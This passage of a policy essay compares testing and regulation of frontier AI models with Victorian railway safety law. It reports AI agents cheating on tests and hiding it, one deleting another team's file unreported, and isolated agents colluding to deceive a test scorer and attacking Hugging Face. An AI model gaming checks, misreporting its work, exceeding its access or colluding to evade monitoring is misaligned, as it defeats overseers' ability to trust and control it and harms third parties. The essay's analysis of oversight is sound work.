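The formula holds only if each trial provides new information. If a tester runs 100 prompts 100 times each, and the model nearly always responds to a given prompt in the same way, the 10,000 trials provide little more information than 100 would. The bound is then about 3 per cent instead of 0.03 per cent, and would allow three million failures a day.

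Successful attacks are also concentrated among a minority of attackers. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests by the AI security company Gray Swan, includes contests in which people try to make models break their rules. It reports 157,308 successes in 5.7 million attempts, or 2.8 per cent. But only 1,179 of the 4,508 participants had any success, and they averaged 133 each. Some of the others may have given up early, but skill and the reuse of methods that work must explain much of the difference. A tester who never found the right method could fail thousands of times to break a model that a better attacker would break repeatedly.

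Agents that work together also influence one another. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents built on six frontier models. Agents that rarely cheated when working alone usually cheated after seeing a teammate cheat. The share that cheated was 94 per cent when the teammate's cheat had been accepted and 34 per cent when an AI reviewer had rejected it. In networks of 256 agents, 44 per cent of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2 per cent of the rest. Tests on single agents could therefore badly underestimate the failure rate of a group.

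The trials must also resemble actual use. Suppose one use in a thousand is in a language that the testers left out, and the model always fails in it. The model could pass all 10,000 trials and still fail 100,000 times a day, more than three times the supposed upper bound. A random sample of 10,000 real uses would include about ten in that language and almost certainly reveal the fault. But there are no real uses to sample before release, and people find new uses afterwards.

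Engineers can reduce this problem by limiting the conditions in which a system operates. Lefebvre Renard and colleagues describe a program that looks for defects in photographs of welds. Experts specified acceptable brightness, rotation of up to 30 degrees either way and displacement of up to five millimetres, so software can check whether a new photograph falls within those limits. A similar list is hard to imagine for a general-purpose model, which people choose largely because they can ask it anything.

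A bridge load test supports much stronger conclusions than a test of an AI model. When a span at Torksey held 144 tons, engineers could be confident that it would hold 100 tons placed in the same way, because the lighter load would strain every part of the girder less. Wind and fatigue aside, they needed to test only the heaviest load. Requests to a model have no comparable order from light to heavy. A model may refuse a plain request for dangerous help and then grant it when the user presents it as part of a story.

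Tiny changes can matter as well. Lefebvre Renard and colleagues show an attack on a program that classifies railway signals. In attacks of this kind, someone alters an image slightly, perhaps too slightly for a person to notice, and the program gets it wrong. Mathematicians can sometimes guarantee that this will not happen within a certain distance of a tested input. A model f has a certificate of size c at an input x if, for every change δ smaller than c:

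f(x + δ) = f(x)

One way to obtain a certificate is to build the model so that each score cannot change faster than a known rate, K, as the input changes. Suppose the model scores "red" m higher than "green". An input change of size δ can lower the red score and raise the green score by at most Kδ each, so the answer cannot switch from red to green until δ reaches m/(2K). If m is 0.6 and K is 1, no change smaller than 0.3 can cause the switch.

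This is AI's closest equivalent to the physics of the girder, but it covers only a small area around each tested input. It also works better for images than for language, where a small change such as adding the word "not" can reverse the meaning of a text.

### Measuring failures without explaining them

The limits on testing matter most for failures that must be extremely rare. Many current models fail often enough for ordinary tests to show large differences between them. Gray Swan's reward hacking test, published in December 2026, measures how often agents running on 20 models cheat on ordinary tasks. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes an agent that had to free up space in storage shared by several teams. The agent deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and finished without reporting this.

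| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0 |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 14.1 |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6 |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8 |

Researchers could measure the cheating without explaining it. The gap between 0.8 and 62.8 per cent is far too large to be due to chance, and a customer or regulator could act on it. Google's models range from 8.0 to 62.8 per cent, so knowing who developed a model is a poor substitute for testing it.

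The test is less reliable for small differences. It uses 25 scenarios and repeats each variant five times, and the 95 per cent range for Opus 5.5's cheating rate runs from 1.2 to 7.8 per cent. That is precise enough to enforce a limit of 20 per cent but not one of 5 per cent. To show that a model cheats in fewer than one run in 100, a tester would need about 300 independent runs with no cheating.

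The ranking also depends on the hazard. Google's newest models were among the best at resisting hidden instructions in the material they read, while OpenAI and Anthropic did not lead on that test. A single safety score would not show this. Gray Swan funds its own public tests and has a written policy on conflicts of interest, but it also sells private tests to developers.

In July 2026, AISI reported that models had cheated in its tests of hacking ability. According to a Chinese news report, *最新安全评估报告* (茄子, 2026), OpenAI's GPT-5.4 tried to cheat in 67 of 475 runs (14.1 per cent), the highest rate of five models. Claude Mythos Preview had the lowest rate, at 7.8 per cent. If the runs were independent, the 95 per cent confidence intervals would be about 11 to 17 per cent and 5 to 10 per cent, so the difference is probably real. The models did not always admit to cheating when researchers asked,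 and their written reasoning did not reveal every case.

AISI used another model to review the full record of each run, and warns that its figures are minimum estimates because the reviewer may have missed some cheating. Any standard based on detected cheating therefore has a serious weakness, because a model that cheats skilfully could score better than one that cheats clumsily. This will matter more as models improve. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports AISI's warning that more capable models could cheat in ways that are harder to detect and more harmful, even if they cheat no more often.

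### How AI models compare with iron

In several respects, AI testers are much better placed than Victorian engineers. The girder that broke at Norwood Junction had a flaw that tests on another girder would not have revealed. Copies of a model have identical weights, so a fault in one is present in all of them. Testers can also repeat a trial from the same starting point and change one word of the prompt, whereas Fairbairn had to repair his girder and continue testing it.

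Tests of AI models are also quick and cheap. Fairbairn needed nearly two years to apply a few million loads to a single girder, while Gray Swan has collected 8.5 million test conversations with 147 models since September 2024. Many copies of a model can run at once, which helps when testing against very strict standards. The strictest railway standard, which applies to functions such as interlocking, allows fewer than one dangerous failure in 100 million hours, according to Lefebvre Renard and colleagues. By the 3/n rule, one device would have to run for 300 million hours, or about 34,000 years, without such a failure to show that it meets this standard. Ten thousand copies of a program could accumulate those hours in less than three and a half years, but this would help only if the copies faced different situations.

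Investigators can also have a complete record of what an AI agent did. At Clayton, Tyler had to compare clocks that disagreed and decide which signalman to believe. The software around an AI agent can log every instruction, action and reply with the time, and AISI's reviewers worked from records of this kind, although a log doesn't necessarily show why the agent acted as it did. A developer that runs a model on its own computers can also withdraw it from everyone at once, while a railway company had to replace its cast-iron bridges one by one. A developer that publishes a model's weights can neither log what other people's copies do nor withdraw them.

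Frequent releases of new models make faults harder to find and bound. Gray Swan lists five models from Google and OpenAI with dates between 10 and 18 November 2026. Wöhler's results were still useful for axles made decades later because iron's behaviour had not changed, whereas a new AI model may not share its predecessor's faults. Claude Opus 5 cheated in 14.1 per cent of Gray Swan's runs and Opus 5.5 in 4.1 per cent, but the improvement may not continue in the next version. Testers therefore have to start again with each release, and a study as long as Fairbairn's might be out of date before it finished.

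Using many identical copies of a model also makes its faults more dangerous. When an axle broke, other axles of the same design usually kept running, because each had its own history of wear. A prompt that bypasses one copy's safeguards will probably work on the others, and anyone can publish it. The fault can then cause harm in thousands of places on the same day, before investigators have understood the first case. Agents can also work together. Faisal recounts that in July 2026 about 1,200 OpenAI agents that were supposed to be isolated exchanged more than 70,000 messages on an unauthorised bulletin board while looking for ways to deceive the scorer of a hacking test. The episode included an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

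The most serious disadvantage is that some possible harms are too large to learn from afterwards. Railway engineers learned from the deadly accidents at Versailles, the Dee and the Tay, but each was confined to one train. Buhl and colleagues are concerned with catastrophes that could kill tens of thousands of people or cost hundreds of billions of dollars. As an illustration, they suggest requiring that a model have less than a one in ten million chance each year of causing an event that kills at least 1,000 people. By the 3/n rule, a developer would need 30 million years of operation without such an event to demonstrate this from experience alone. Running more copies would not solve the problem, because they would all operate in the same world, and a single failure would be the disaster the standard was meant to prevent.

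## Testing AI models before release

As of December 2026, neither the European Union nor the United States has a law that requires developers to get official approval before releasing a frontier model. Developers do most of the testing themselves or hire others to do it. Existing laws mainly require them to document how they test and to publish or hand over some of the results. Even so, American officials have delayed one release and forced two other models out of public use, without any statute written for the purpose.

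### European and state laws

The EU's AI Act of 2024 has special rules for general-purpose models that pose what it calls systemic risk. It presumes that a model poses this risk if its training used more than 10^25 computing operations, a tenth of the limit in the California bill that Newsom vetoed. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of knowing that a model will pass the Act's threshold. It must also reduce any large-scale risks, protect the weights from theft, and test the model, including by trying to make it misbehave. These duties have applied since August 2025, and the Commission has had the power to enforce them since August 2026. Models already on the market in August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

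The Commission does not approve models in advance. It can demand documents, test a model itself or appoint experts to do so, and require access to the model and its source code. If it finds a serious risk, it can require the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Fines go up to 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. By contrast, the Board of Trade after 1842 had most of its power before a line opened and almost none afterwards.

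A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, adds detail. A developer that signs it promises to send the Commission a report on each model by the time of release, explaining why the remaining risk is acceptable. It also promises that independent evaluators will normally test the model. Most leading American developers signed, but Meta refused. A developer that doesn't sign must show in some other way that it complies with the Act.

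California's SB 53, which Newsom signed a year after vetoing the earlier bill, took effect in January 2026. It covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and its main duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a framework for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks, and follow it. By the time they release a new model, they must also publish a summary of their risk assessments and say how much outside evaluators were involved. A developer that used none can comply by saying so. The state cannot delay a release, but its attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

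New York's legislature went further in 2025 and passed a bill that barred developers from releasing a model if doing so would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The bill defined critical harm but not unreasonable risk. The steamboat law of 1838 had a similar weakness, since it never defined a safe boiler. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill, known as the RAISE Act, that December after agreeing on amendments that removed the ban and brought the text close to California's. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

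### Federal review and the White House Accord

The White House's executive order of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, set up a voluntary federal review of AI models. The National Security Agency uses a classified test of hacking ability to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". A developer can then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before sharing it with other trusted partners. The order expressly does not authorise a compulsory licence.

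Ten days later the Commerce Department put export controls on two Anthropic models, Mythos and Fable, and the public lost access to them. On 26 June OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners, at the government's request and after telling officials who the partners were. On 8 July Axios reported that the government had cleared a broad launch. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the Center for American Progress, a think tank critical of the administration, argues from these events that the review is voluntary in name only. Two episodes are not much evidence of a system, but the export controls gave every other developer a good reason to agree to a request like the one OpenAI received. The think tank accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate, and objects mainly to the secrecy and the lack of any check on the president.

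The legal website Just Security argues that the government could not lawfully have created compulsory licensing without authority from Congress, and that the courts would soon have blocked an attempt. A developer that refused a request might therefore win in court, but it could lose a lot of sales while waiting for a ruling.

Officials finished the detailed rules for the review in August but did not publish them, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). Conner (2026), who also wrote the think tank's analysis, found in *The Many Open Questions* that it was still unclear in mid-October which models the rules covered. The Act of 1842 was stricter about disclosure by the state, because an order to postpone bound a railway company only if the inspecting officer's report came with it.

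The White House Accord of September 2026 is a separate voluntary agreement with SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* (2026) describes four layers of oversight, including internal controls, independent audits and supervision by company boards, and reports that the White House was considering giving them legal force. The Accord originally had no dates. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists those that the companies agreed in December:

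- By 31 December 2026, each company is to form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor, and announce a timetable for technical safety controls.
- By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance.

Stan points out that the auditors have no deadline. Each company also sets its own standards, so an auditor may only be able to confirm that the company has met them.

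### The bills in Congress

Rep. Jay Obernolte's office announced the main federal bill, the FRONTIER Act, on 23 July in *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026). The bill's duties increase with the size of the developer, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office. Anyone who trains a model with more than 10^26 operations must publish a report on its abilities and risks by the time of release. Developers with revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion of AI spending over three years must also publish a safety framework, follow it, and pay for an audit each year. Above $5 billion of revenue and $10 billion of spending, a developer must retain an independent verification organisation, licensed by a new official in the Commerce Department, to assess continuously whether its precautions are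 adequate.

The bill would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend a model's development, release or internal use after finding an imminent catastrophic risk. It defines a catastrophic risk roughly as a risk of at least 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. A provisional order would last 45 days and a final order 90, and the Secretary could renew a final order only after making a new finding. Every order would have to state its reasons and the conditions for lifting it. The procedure closely resembles that of 1842, when the Board had to send an officer back before each further postponement. But the bill's grounds for suspension are far narrower. An inspecting officer only had to find a danger to the public, such as the missing gates at Ballynahinch, which would not have met the bill's test.

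The House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would let officials raise its threshold of 10^26 operations but not lower it, although DeepSeek R1 had already shown that a capable model can need far less computing. The bill also treats precautions as acceptable if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. A very useful model could therefore pass with a risk that would disqualify a less useful one, and two honest assessors could easily disagree about both the benefits and the risk.

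In October 2026 Politico published a rival draft that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) summarises it. Evaluators would register with the Commerce Department, assess developers and their models periodically, and report any imminent risk within 72 hours. The government could block a model only for an imminent risk that a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control would cause harm on the same scale as in the FRONTIER Act.

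Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, strongly prefers the FRONTIER Act to Anthropic's draft bill. Under Anthropic's draft, evaluators could certify themselves, and the department would have to persuade a federal court before it could stop a model. The court would have to consider the harm an order would do to the developer, its users and the public, but the draft did not require it to consider the harm of leaving the model alone. Officials could never set standards for evaluators or define a safe model. Hashim credits the draft with better provisions on company security and on models that escape containment. Both bills would override most state laws on frontier models, including California's and New York's.

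Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, replied that the company's draft bill did not include "everything we would ultimately like to see passed into law" (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*). *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the company promised to rewrite the part on state laws.

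No bill of this kind has become law. According to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act*, the main one was pending in a House committee in September. Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026) found that no AI bill had reached the House floor by the middle of that month. Any bill Congress has not passed by the end of its term in early January 2027 will lapse, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

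The table compares these measures with the Act of 1842.

| Measure | Who tests | Access | Can the state delay release? | Penalty | Models (or lines) already in use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Act of 1842 | The Board's inspecting officers | The line, its equipment and its working arrangements | Yes, by up to a month at a time, with a report | £20 a day | No opening inspection |
| EU AI Act | Developer; the Commission may also test | Documents, model and source code on demand | No approval needed, but the Commission can restrict a model | Up to 3% of turnover or €15 million | Covered, with until August 2027 for the oldest |
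| California SB 53 | Developer | Reports only | No | Up to $1 million per violation | New report after a substantial change |
| New York RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Developer | Reports only | No | Up to $1 million, then $3 million | Much as in California |
| Federal order of June 2026 | Federal agencies | The model, for up to 30 days | Not under the order | None | Not covered |
| White House Accord | Company team and hired auditor | Not fixed | No | None | Not fixed |
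| FRONTIER Act (bill) | Developer; licensed verifier for the largest | Unredacted records at any time | Yes, by 45 or 90 days, for imminent catastrophic risk | Up to $1 million a day; $10 million for defying an order | Same orders apply |
| Anthropic's draft | Registered evaluators | Periodic evaluations | Only through a court | – | A court could also block use |

The railway fine of £20 a day was serious for a small company but trivial for a large one, and the FRONTIER Act has a milder form of the same problem. Its penalty of $10 million a day for defying an order would be more than twice the daily revenue of the smallest developer in its top tier, which is about $4.6 million. A developer with revenue of $50 billion a year would earn $10 million in under two hours, though the bill also makes wilful defiance a crime. Europe's maximum fine of 3 per cent of annual revenue would cost the larger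 developer $1.5 billion.

### The safety case

Under the Act of 1842, the state had to find a danger before it could postpone a railway's opening. A safety case reverses this burden. The developer has to use a structured argument, supported by evidence, to convince someone else that a system is safe enough for a stated use.

Buhl and colleagues divide an AI safety case into four parts: the objective, the scope, the arguments and the evidence. Suppose a developer wants to show that its model will not help an unskilled criminal break into a hospital's computers. The objective would state how much risk is tolerable. The scope would be one version of the model, sold through the developer's service with its filters switched on. The developer might argue that the model usually refuses such requests, that the filters stop most of what it doesn't refuse, and that staff would notice the rest in time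 to cut off the user. Each claim needs its own evidence, such as the results of attempts to defeat the filters.

This layout shows an assessor which parts of the case to challenge. If someone finds a phrase that gets past both the refusals and the filters, the case depends entirely on the staff, and the assessor can ask how many of them work at night. The layout also shows when the case stops being valid. If the developer publishes the weights, anyone can run the model without the filters, and two of the three steps no longer apply.

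Britain introduced safety cases for railways in 1994, as the government was breaking up and selling the national operator, British Rail. Railtrack, the company that took over the track and signals, needed a state regulator, the Health and Safety Executive, to accept its safety case. The train operators needed Railtrack to accept theirs, although Railtrack earned its income by charging them to use its track. In October 1999 a train passed a red signal at Ladbroke Grove, in west London, and hit another almost head-on, killing 31 people. Drivers had passed the same signal at red eight times in the previous six years. Railtrack and both train operators were operating under accepted safety cases at the time of the crash. From 2000 the operators needed the regulator, rather than Railtrack, to accept their cases, and in 2006 the government replaced safety cases with certificates based on how well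 a company manages safety.

Critics say that safety cases easily become mere paperwork, and the best evidence is the recent safety case for the Royal Air Force's Nimrod fleet. In 2006 a Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people aboard. Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the official review, reported in 2009 that the safety case's writers had assumed from the start that the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for about 30 years. They had also left about 40 per cent of the hazards they identified unresolved. The railway company at Clayton Tunnel had reasoned in much the same way after eight or nine years without an accident.

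Haddon-Cave recommended keeping safety cases but making them shorter and having them written by people who knew the aircraft, not by outside consultants. For AI, it would also help if the assessor could run its own tests instead of relying on the developer's. The European code calls for developers to state the conditions under which their justification would no longer hold, which makes it harder to copy last year's case for this year's model. In its 2025 report on sabotage, Anthropic admitted low confidence in one of the report's main premises. A regulator would have to decide whether to reward such an admission or reject the case because of it. If it always rejected the case, developers would soon stop making such admissions.

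### What government testers have found

Britain's AISI tests frontier models before or soon after release, but it depends on developers' cooperation and cannot delay a model's release. In April 2026, the month Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, AISI reported that the model was the first to complete the institute's simulated attack on a small corporate network from start to finish, succeeding in three of ten attempts. Nobody was defending the network, so the result did not show that the model could break into a well-defended corporate network.

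With only ten attempts, the true success rate could have been anywhere from about 7 to 65 per cent, but even one success was enough to show the danger. Short tests before release are therefore much better at showing that a model has a dangerous ability than at showing that it lacks one. According to the Center for American Progress, the announcement of Mythos's hacking ability also began the process that led to the executive order in June.

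AISI reported in July that models sometimes cheat in hacking tests, so testers need the full record of each run as well as the score. The American order gives the government access to a model but does not mention such records. The FRONTIER Act would give licensed verifiers the developer's unredacted materials at any time, which is far more useful for this purpose.

### A model under the procedure of 1842

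Suppose Parliament's 1842 procedure applied to AI, and a developer plans to release a model on 1 March 2027. The developer must send its first notice by 1 February, and by 19 February a second notice stating when the model will be complete and ready for inspection. An inspecting officer and a few testers arrive on 22 February.

The first inspection goes well for the state. The officer finds that the safety filter runs on the public chat service but not on the version sold to programmers. The developer deletes its logs after a day, so nobody could investigate a complaint made a week later. At weekends no one on duty has authority to shut the model down. These faults are equivalent to the missing gates and signals at Ballynahinch, and the last is a good example of what the Act called an insufficient establishment for working the line. Anyone can check them, and the developer can't seriously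 dispute them. The officer reports that release would endanger the public, so the state postpones it for a month and sends the developer the report.

The officer returns on 25 March and finds all three faults corrected. The testers now make 400 attempts to get usable help with an attack on a power station, and six (1.5 per cent) succeed. The officer thinks this is dangerous. The developer replies that the testers used tricks few criminals would think of, that much of the information is in textbooks, and that a rival's model already on sale does worse. No published list specifies how many attempts to make, which tricks to allow or what rate is too high. Simmons and Fowler could settle a similar dispute at Torksey by loading the bridge and measuring how far it bent, but another test of the model would not settle this one because there is no agreed limit to compare the result with.

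The officer stands firm, and the state orders a second postponement. The developer trains the model further to refuse such requests, so the testers have to start again. In late April they make 600 new attempts and none succeeds, but the true success rate could still be as high as one in 200. At that rate, if criminals made 1,000 such requests a day, five might succeed. The officer has to decide whether this is acceptable. Another officer might decide differently, just as Simmons and Wynne apparently reached different decisions about Fowler's two bridges.

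The state then allows the release in return for promises, as the Board did at Ballynahinch. The developer promises to keep the filter on and to give notice before it adds new tools or publishes the weights. By then it has lost about two months. The first month's delay was its own fault, and it could probably have avoided most of the second month's if the tests had been on a published list, because it would have run them itself before sending its notices.

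Under the FRONTIER Act, an organisation that wants a licence as a verifier would have to propose its own tests and measures, rather than take them from a list in the Act, and the new official would have to find them adequate. Daniel King, of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, supports this because methods can change without a new Act of Congress. This is better than fixing tests in a statute, but a developer could choose the verifier whose tests suited it best, unless officials used their power to set minimum requirements for all assessments. The Board of Trade's memoranda were just as easy to revise, and every railway company received the same one.

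### Use inside the company before release

A larger gap is that the procedure does not cover a developer's internal use of a model before release. In this example, the developer's staff have been using the model since December 2026, letting it write code, run experiments and work unattended on the company's computers, and the developer has not had to notify anyone. The Act of 1842 had a similar gap. It protected passengers, so a company could run goods trains and its own construction trains on an uninspected line for as long as it liked.

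This was tolerable for a railway, although it put workers at risk, because a train on a closed line could not hurt anyone far away. An AI model can cause harm outside the company before it has any customers. The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 were taking a test at the time. Someone could also steal the weights before release, and a model that helps to build its successor could pass on faults that no one has looked for.

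Some newer measures cover developers' internal use of their models. SB 53 requires large developers to send the state regular summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. The FRONTIER Act would require a developer's framework to cover the decision to use a model internally, and would allow emergency orders to stop that use. The European Act's duties, by contrast, depend mainly on whether a developer places a model on the market. Mackenzie Arnold, US policy director at the legal research institute LawAI, has called for "greater visibility into internal deployments" after several cases in which agents escaped their developers' controls.

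A legislature could require the first notice earlier, on the day staff first let a model act unattended with access to the internet or the company's main systems. That day is harder to identify than the opening of a railway, because a developer may test many unfinished versions during training, but it could at least be identified afterwards from the company's own logs.

### Delay, cost, expertise and independence

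Developers object most to delay. According to the lobbying firm BGR's briefing *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an early version of the June order allowed the government 90 days with a model, some in the industry wanted 14, and the signed order allowed 30. OpenAI accepted the limited release of GPT-5.6 but did not want such government access to become "the long-term default". *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026), by the risk-analysis company RANE, warns that restrictions could give Chinese developers an advantage.

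A month's delay matters more to an AI developer than it did to a railway. The Torksey viaduct carried trains for more than a century, so a three-month delay was a very small part of its working life. If a model leads the market for only six months, a 30-day review takes up a sixth of that time. But the review of GPT-5.6 took only 12 days from the limited release to the reported clearance, and selected customers could use the model during that time. Testing can also overlap with the developer's own final checks. The potential for delay is a good reason to keep reviews short and fixed in length, and to publish tests that developers can run in advance. It is a weaker reason to have no review at all, particularly for a model whose weights the developer intends to publish.

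*White House AI Vetting Proposal Is Bad Policy*, from the free-market American Enterprise Institute, argues that licensing protects established companies by keeping newcomers out, and prefers that standards emerge from practice. The current proposals largely spare small firms the cost, since the FRONTIER Act reserves its licensed verifiers for companies that have spent at least $10 billion. Secrecy may harm newcomers more than fees do. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, reports that big companies had seen the unpublished federal rules while open-source developers were largely left out. Publishing the rules would remove that advantage at almost no cost.

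Exempting small firms is risky, however. Byles thought the Board's requirements did most good at the smaller and less progressive railways, and the Armagh disaster happened on the line of a company that had lagged behind. A small developer can also build a dangerous model, especially by altering one whose weights are public. A sensible compromise would be to base exemptions on what a firm's models can do instead of how much it earns, and to have the state pay for testing when a firm cannot afford it.

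A harder question is whether officials know enough to judge. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) criticises the June order for having the director of the NSA both set the standard and decide which models meet it, so that no outsider can catch a mistake. It recommends using federally funded research centres as assessors, with the agencies keeping the final decision. These centres already have secure facilities and technical staff, and they don't depend on developers for money. The proposal would have helped at Torksey, where two outsiders, Pole and Wild, showed that Simmons was wrong. AISI's results suggest that a government can recruit capable testers, although it will have trouble matching developers' pay.

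Avani Desai, whose company Schellman sells AI audits, asks who will audit the auditors under the White House Accord (Desai, 2026, *Schellman CEO*). Schellman has an obvious interest in rules that favour accredited firms, but the question is fair, since the Accord requires companies to hire an auditor by a deadline without saying what qualifies one. Anthropic's draft would let developers pay their evaluators as long as the fee did not depend on the result. This offers little protection, because a developer can hire someone else next time. Charlie Bullock, a lawyer at LawAI quoted by Hashim, predicts that self-certified auditors would compete to offer "the least bothersome audits available at the lowest possible price point".

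Under the FRONTIER Act, officials would have to revoke a verifier's licence if it lost its independence, used obsolete methods or passed models that turned out to be inadequately protected, unless it had warned the developer and the developer had ignored it. Congress's auditors would report every year on whether verifiers were still independent of the industry. These are much better safeguards, but the developer would still choose its verifier, and Railtrack's position before Ladbroke Grove shows why an assessor should not depend on the companies it assesses. Funding verifiers through a levy on all large developers, and having officials assign a verifier to each, would fix this. A verifier's staff could still hope for jobs with a developer, as Coddington's move to the Caledonian Railway illustrates, so the rules would also need a waiting period before assessors could join a company whose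 models they had examined.

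## Reporting AI incidents and turning findings into rules

Any inspection will miss some faults in a model, and some faults cause harm during the inspection. OpenAI was testing its models' hacking ability in July 2026 when its agents attacked Hugging Face. California already required developers to report serious AI incidents. But in August a state official told a hearing that the attack "did not meet the threshold", according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site.

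### What developers must report

California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU's AI Act all require developers to tell a public body about serious incidents.

| | SB 53 | RAISE Act (from January 2027) | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who reports | Developers of frontier models | Developers of frontier models | Developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk |
| To whom | California's Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services | The European Commission's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
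| Usual deadline | 15 days after discovery | 72 hours after the developer has good reason to believe an incident has happened | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under the code of practice |
| Imminent danger to life | 24 hours, to the police or another suitable authority | 24 hours, to the police or another suitable authority | No separate deadline |

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) lists four kinds of "critical safety incident":

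- Someone gets at a model's weights without permission, and death or injury results.
- A catastrophic risk comes about and does harm. The law reserves this term for more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion of damage, from a single incident.
- The developer loses control of a model, and death or injury results.
- A model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. Tests designed to provoke such behaviour don't count.

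Only the last of these can happen without anyone being harmed. If a thief copied the weights of the most capable model in the world and nobody was hurt, the developer would not have to report it. An analysis for the California State Assembly described the aim as tracking "severe or high-risk events", but the definition leaves out most high-risk events that cause no harm. LawAI thinks it is "far from clear" whether the Hugging Face attack was reportable under the Californian law, the New York law or a similar Illinois law. The European Act also defines a serious incident by the harm it causes, although it counts serious damage to property or the environment even when the damage is well below $1 billion.

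These laws therefore do not cover most near misses, just as the railway Acts did not cover the station master's warning at Rhyl. Gleb Tsipursky argues in Independent Australia's *AI near misses* (2026) that AI should have the near-miss reporting that aviation and healthcare have. The practical difficulty is the number of reports. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, quotes an Axios report from September that OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers were examining tens of thousands of episodes of unexpected behaviour. No small office could read that many. The railway Act of 1871 dealt with a similar problem by letting the Board of Trade name kinds of dangerous accident that companies had to report even if nobody was hurt.

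The deadlines also depend on the developer noticing the incident. Everyone near a train collision knew it had happened, but an agent can break into another company's computers without its developer finding out. The think tank CNAS (2026) warned in July that developers' monitoring may be too weak to catch such episodes. OpenAI has said it learned of the attack days later, from Hugging Face. New York's rule is better here because the 72 hours begin once the developer has enough facts for a reasonable belief that an incident occurred, so the developer can't delay the report by putting off a formal conclusion. But a developer that keeps poor records may not have those facts.

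### Confidentiality and protection

An incident report in California can be very brief. It must give the date, a short plain description, the reasons the incident qualifies, and whether it involved internal use of a model. New York requires the same four things, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*, and members of the public can also report incidents in both states.

The public cannot read the Californian reports because SB 53 exempts them from the state's public records law. But officials may pass them to the legislature, the governor, the federal government or other state agencies, though CalMatters (2025) notes that even these readers may get copies with trade secrets removed. From January 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must produce an anonymized yearly summary. New York's office will also publish annual reports, according to Engadget's *Governor Hochul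 signs New York's AI safety act*.

SB 53 keeps an incident report from newspapers and competitors but does not bar a court from admitting it as evidence. The railway system after 1871 was nearly the reverse, since it kept companies' returns out of court but made the Board publish its inspectors' reports, company names included. Under SB 53, a developer's lawyers will therefore want the description of an incident to be as short and plain as the law allows, and the public won't get an independent account of what it leaves out.

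SB 53 protects people more than documents. A developer may not punish an employee who tells the state attorney general about a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. If the employee shows that the report contributed to a dismissal, the developer must prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have dismissed the person anyway. Large developers must also offer an anonymous internal reporting channel and give anyone who uses it monthly updates on what they have done. But the law covers only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical incidents. An engineer on another team who notices a danger has to rely on California's older, more general protections.

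Under SB 53, every frontier developer must report incidents, but only those with revenue above $500 million can be fined for not doing so.

### Who can demand the evidence

California's Office of Emergency Services must review the reports it receives, but SB 53 gives it no power to demand logs or question staff. The European Commission can require documents and access to the model. American officials have had to investigate with general powers meant for other purposes.

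The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which acts against unfair and deceptive business practices, confirmed in October 2026 that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI, according to CBS News. It reportedly wanted documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy. Later that month, according to Axios, it demanded testimony from Anthropic executives and said that people at other AI companies had received such demands too. This power is similar in reach to the railway inspectors' 1871 power to summon witnesses. But the FTC is looking for a breach of consumer law, and a company that may be prosecuted has good reason to answer narrowly.

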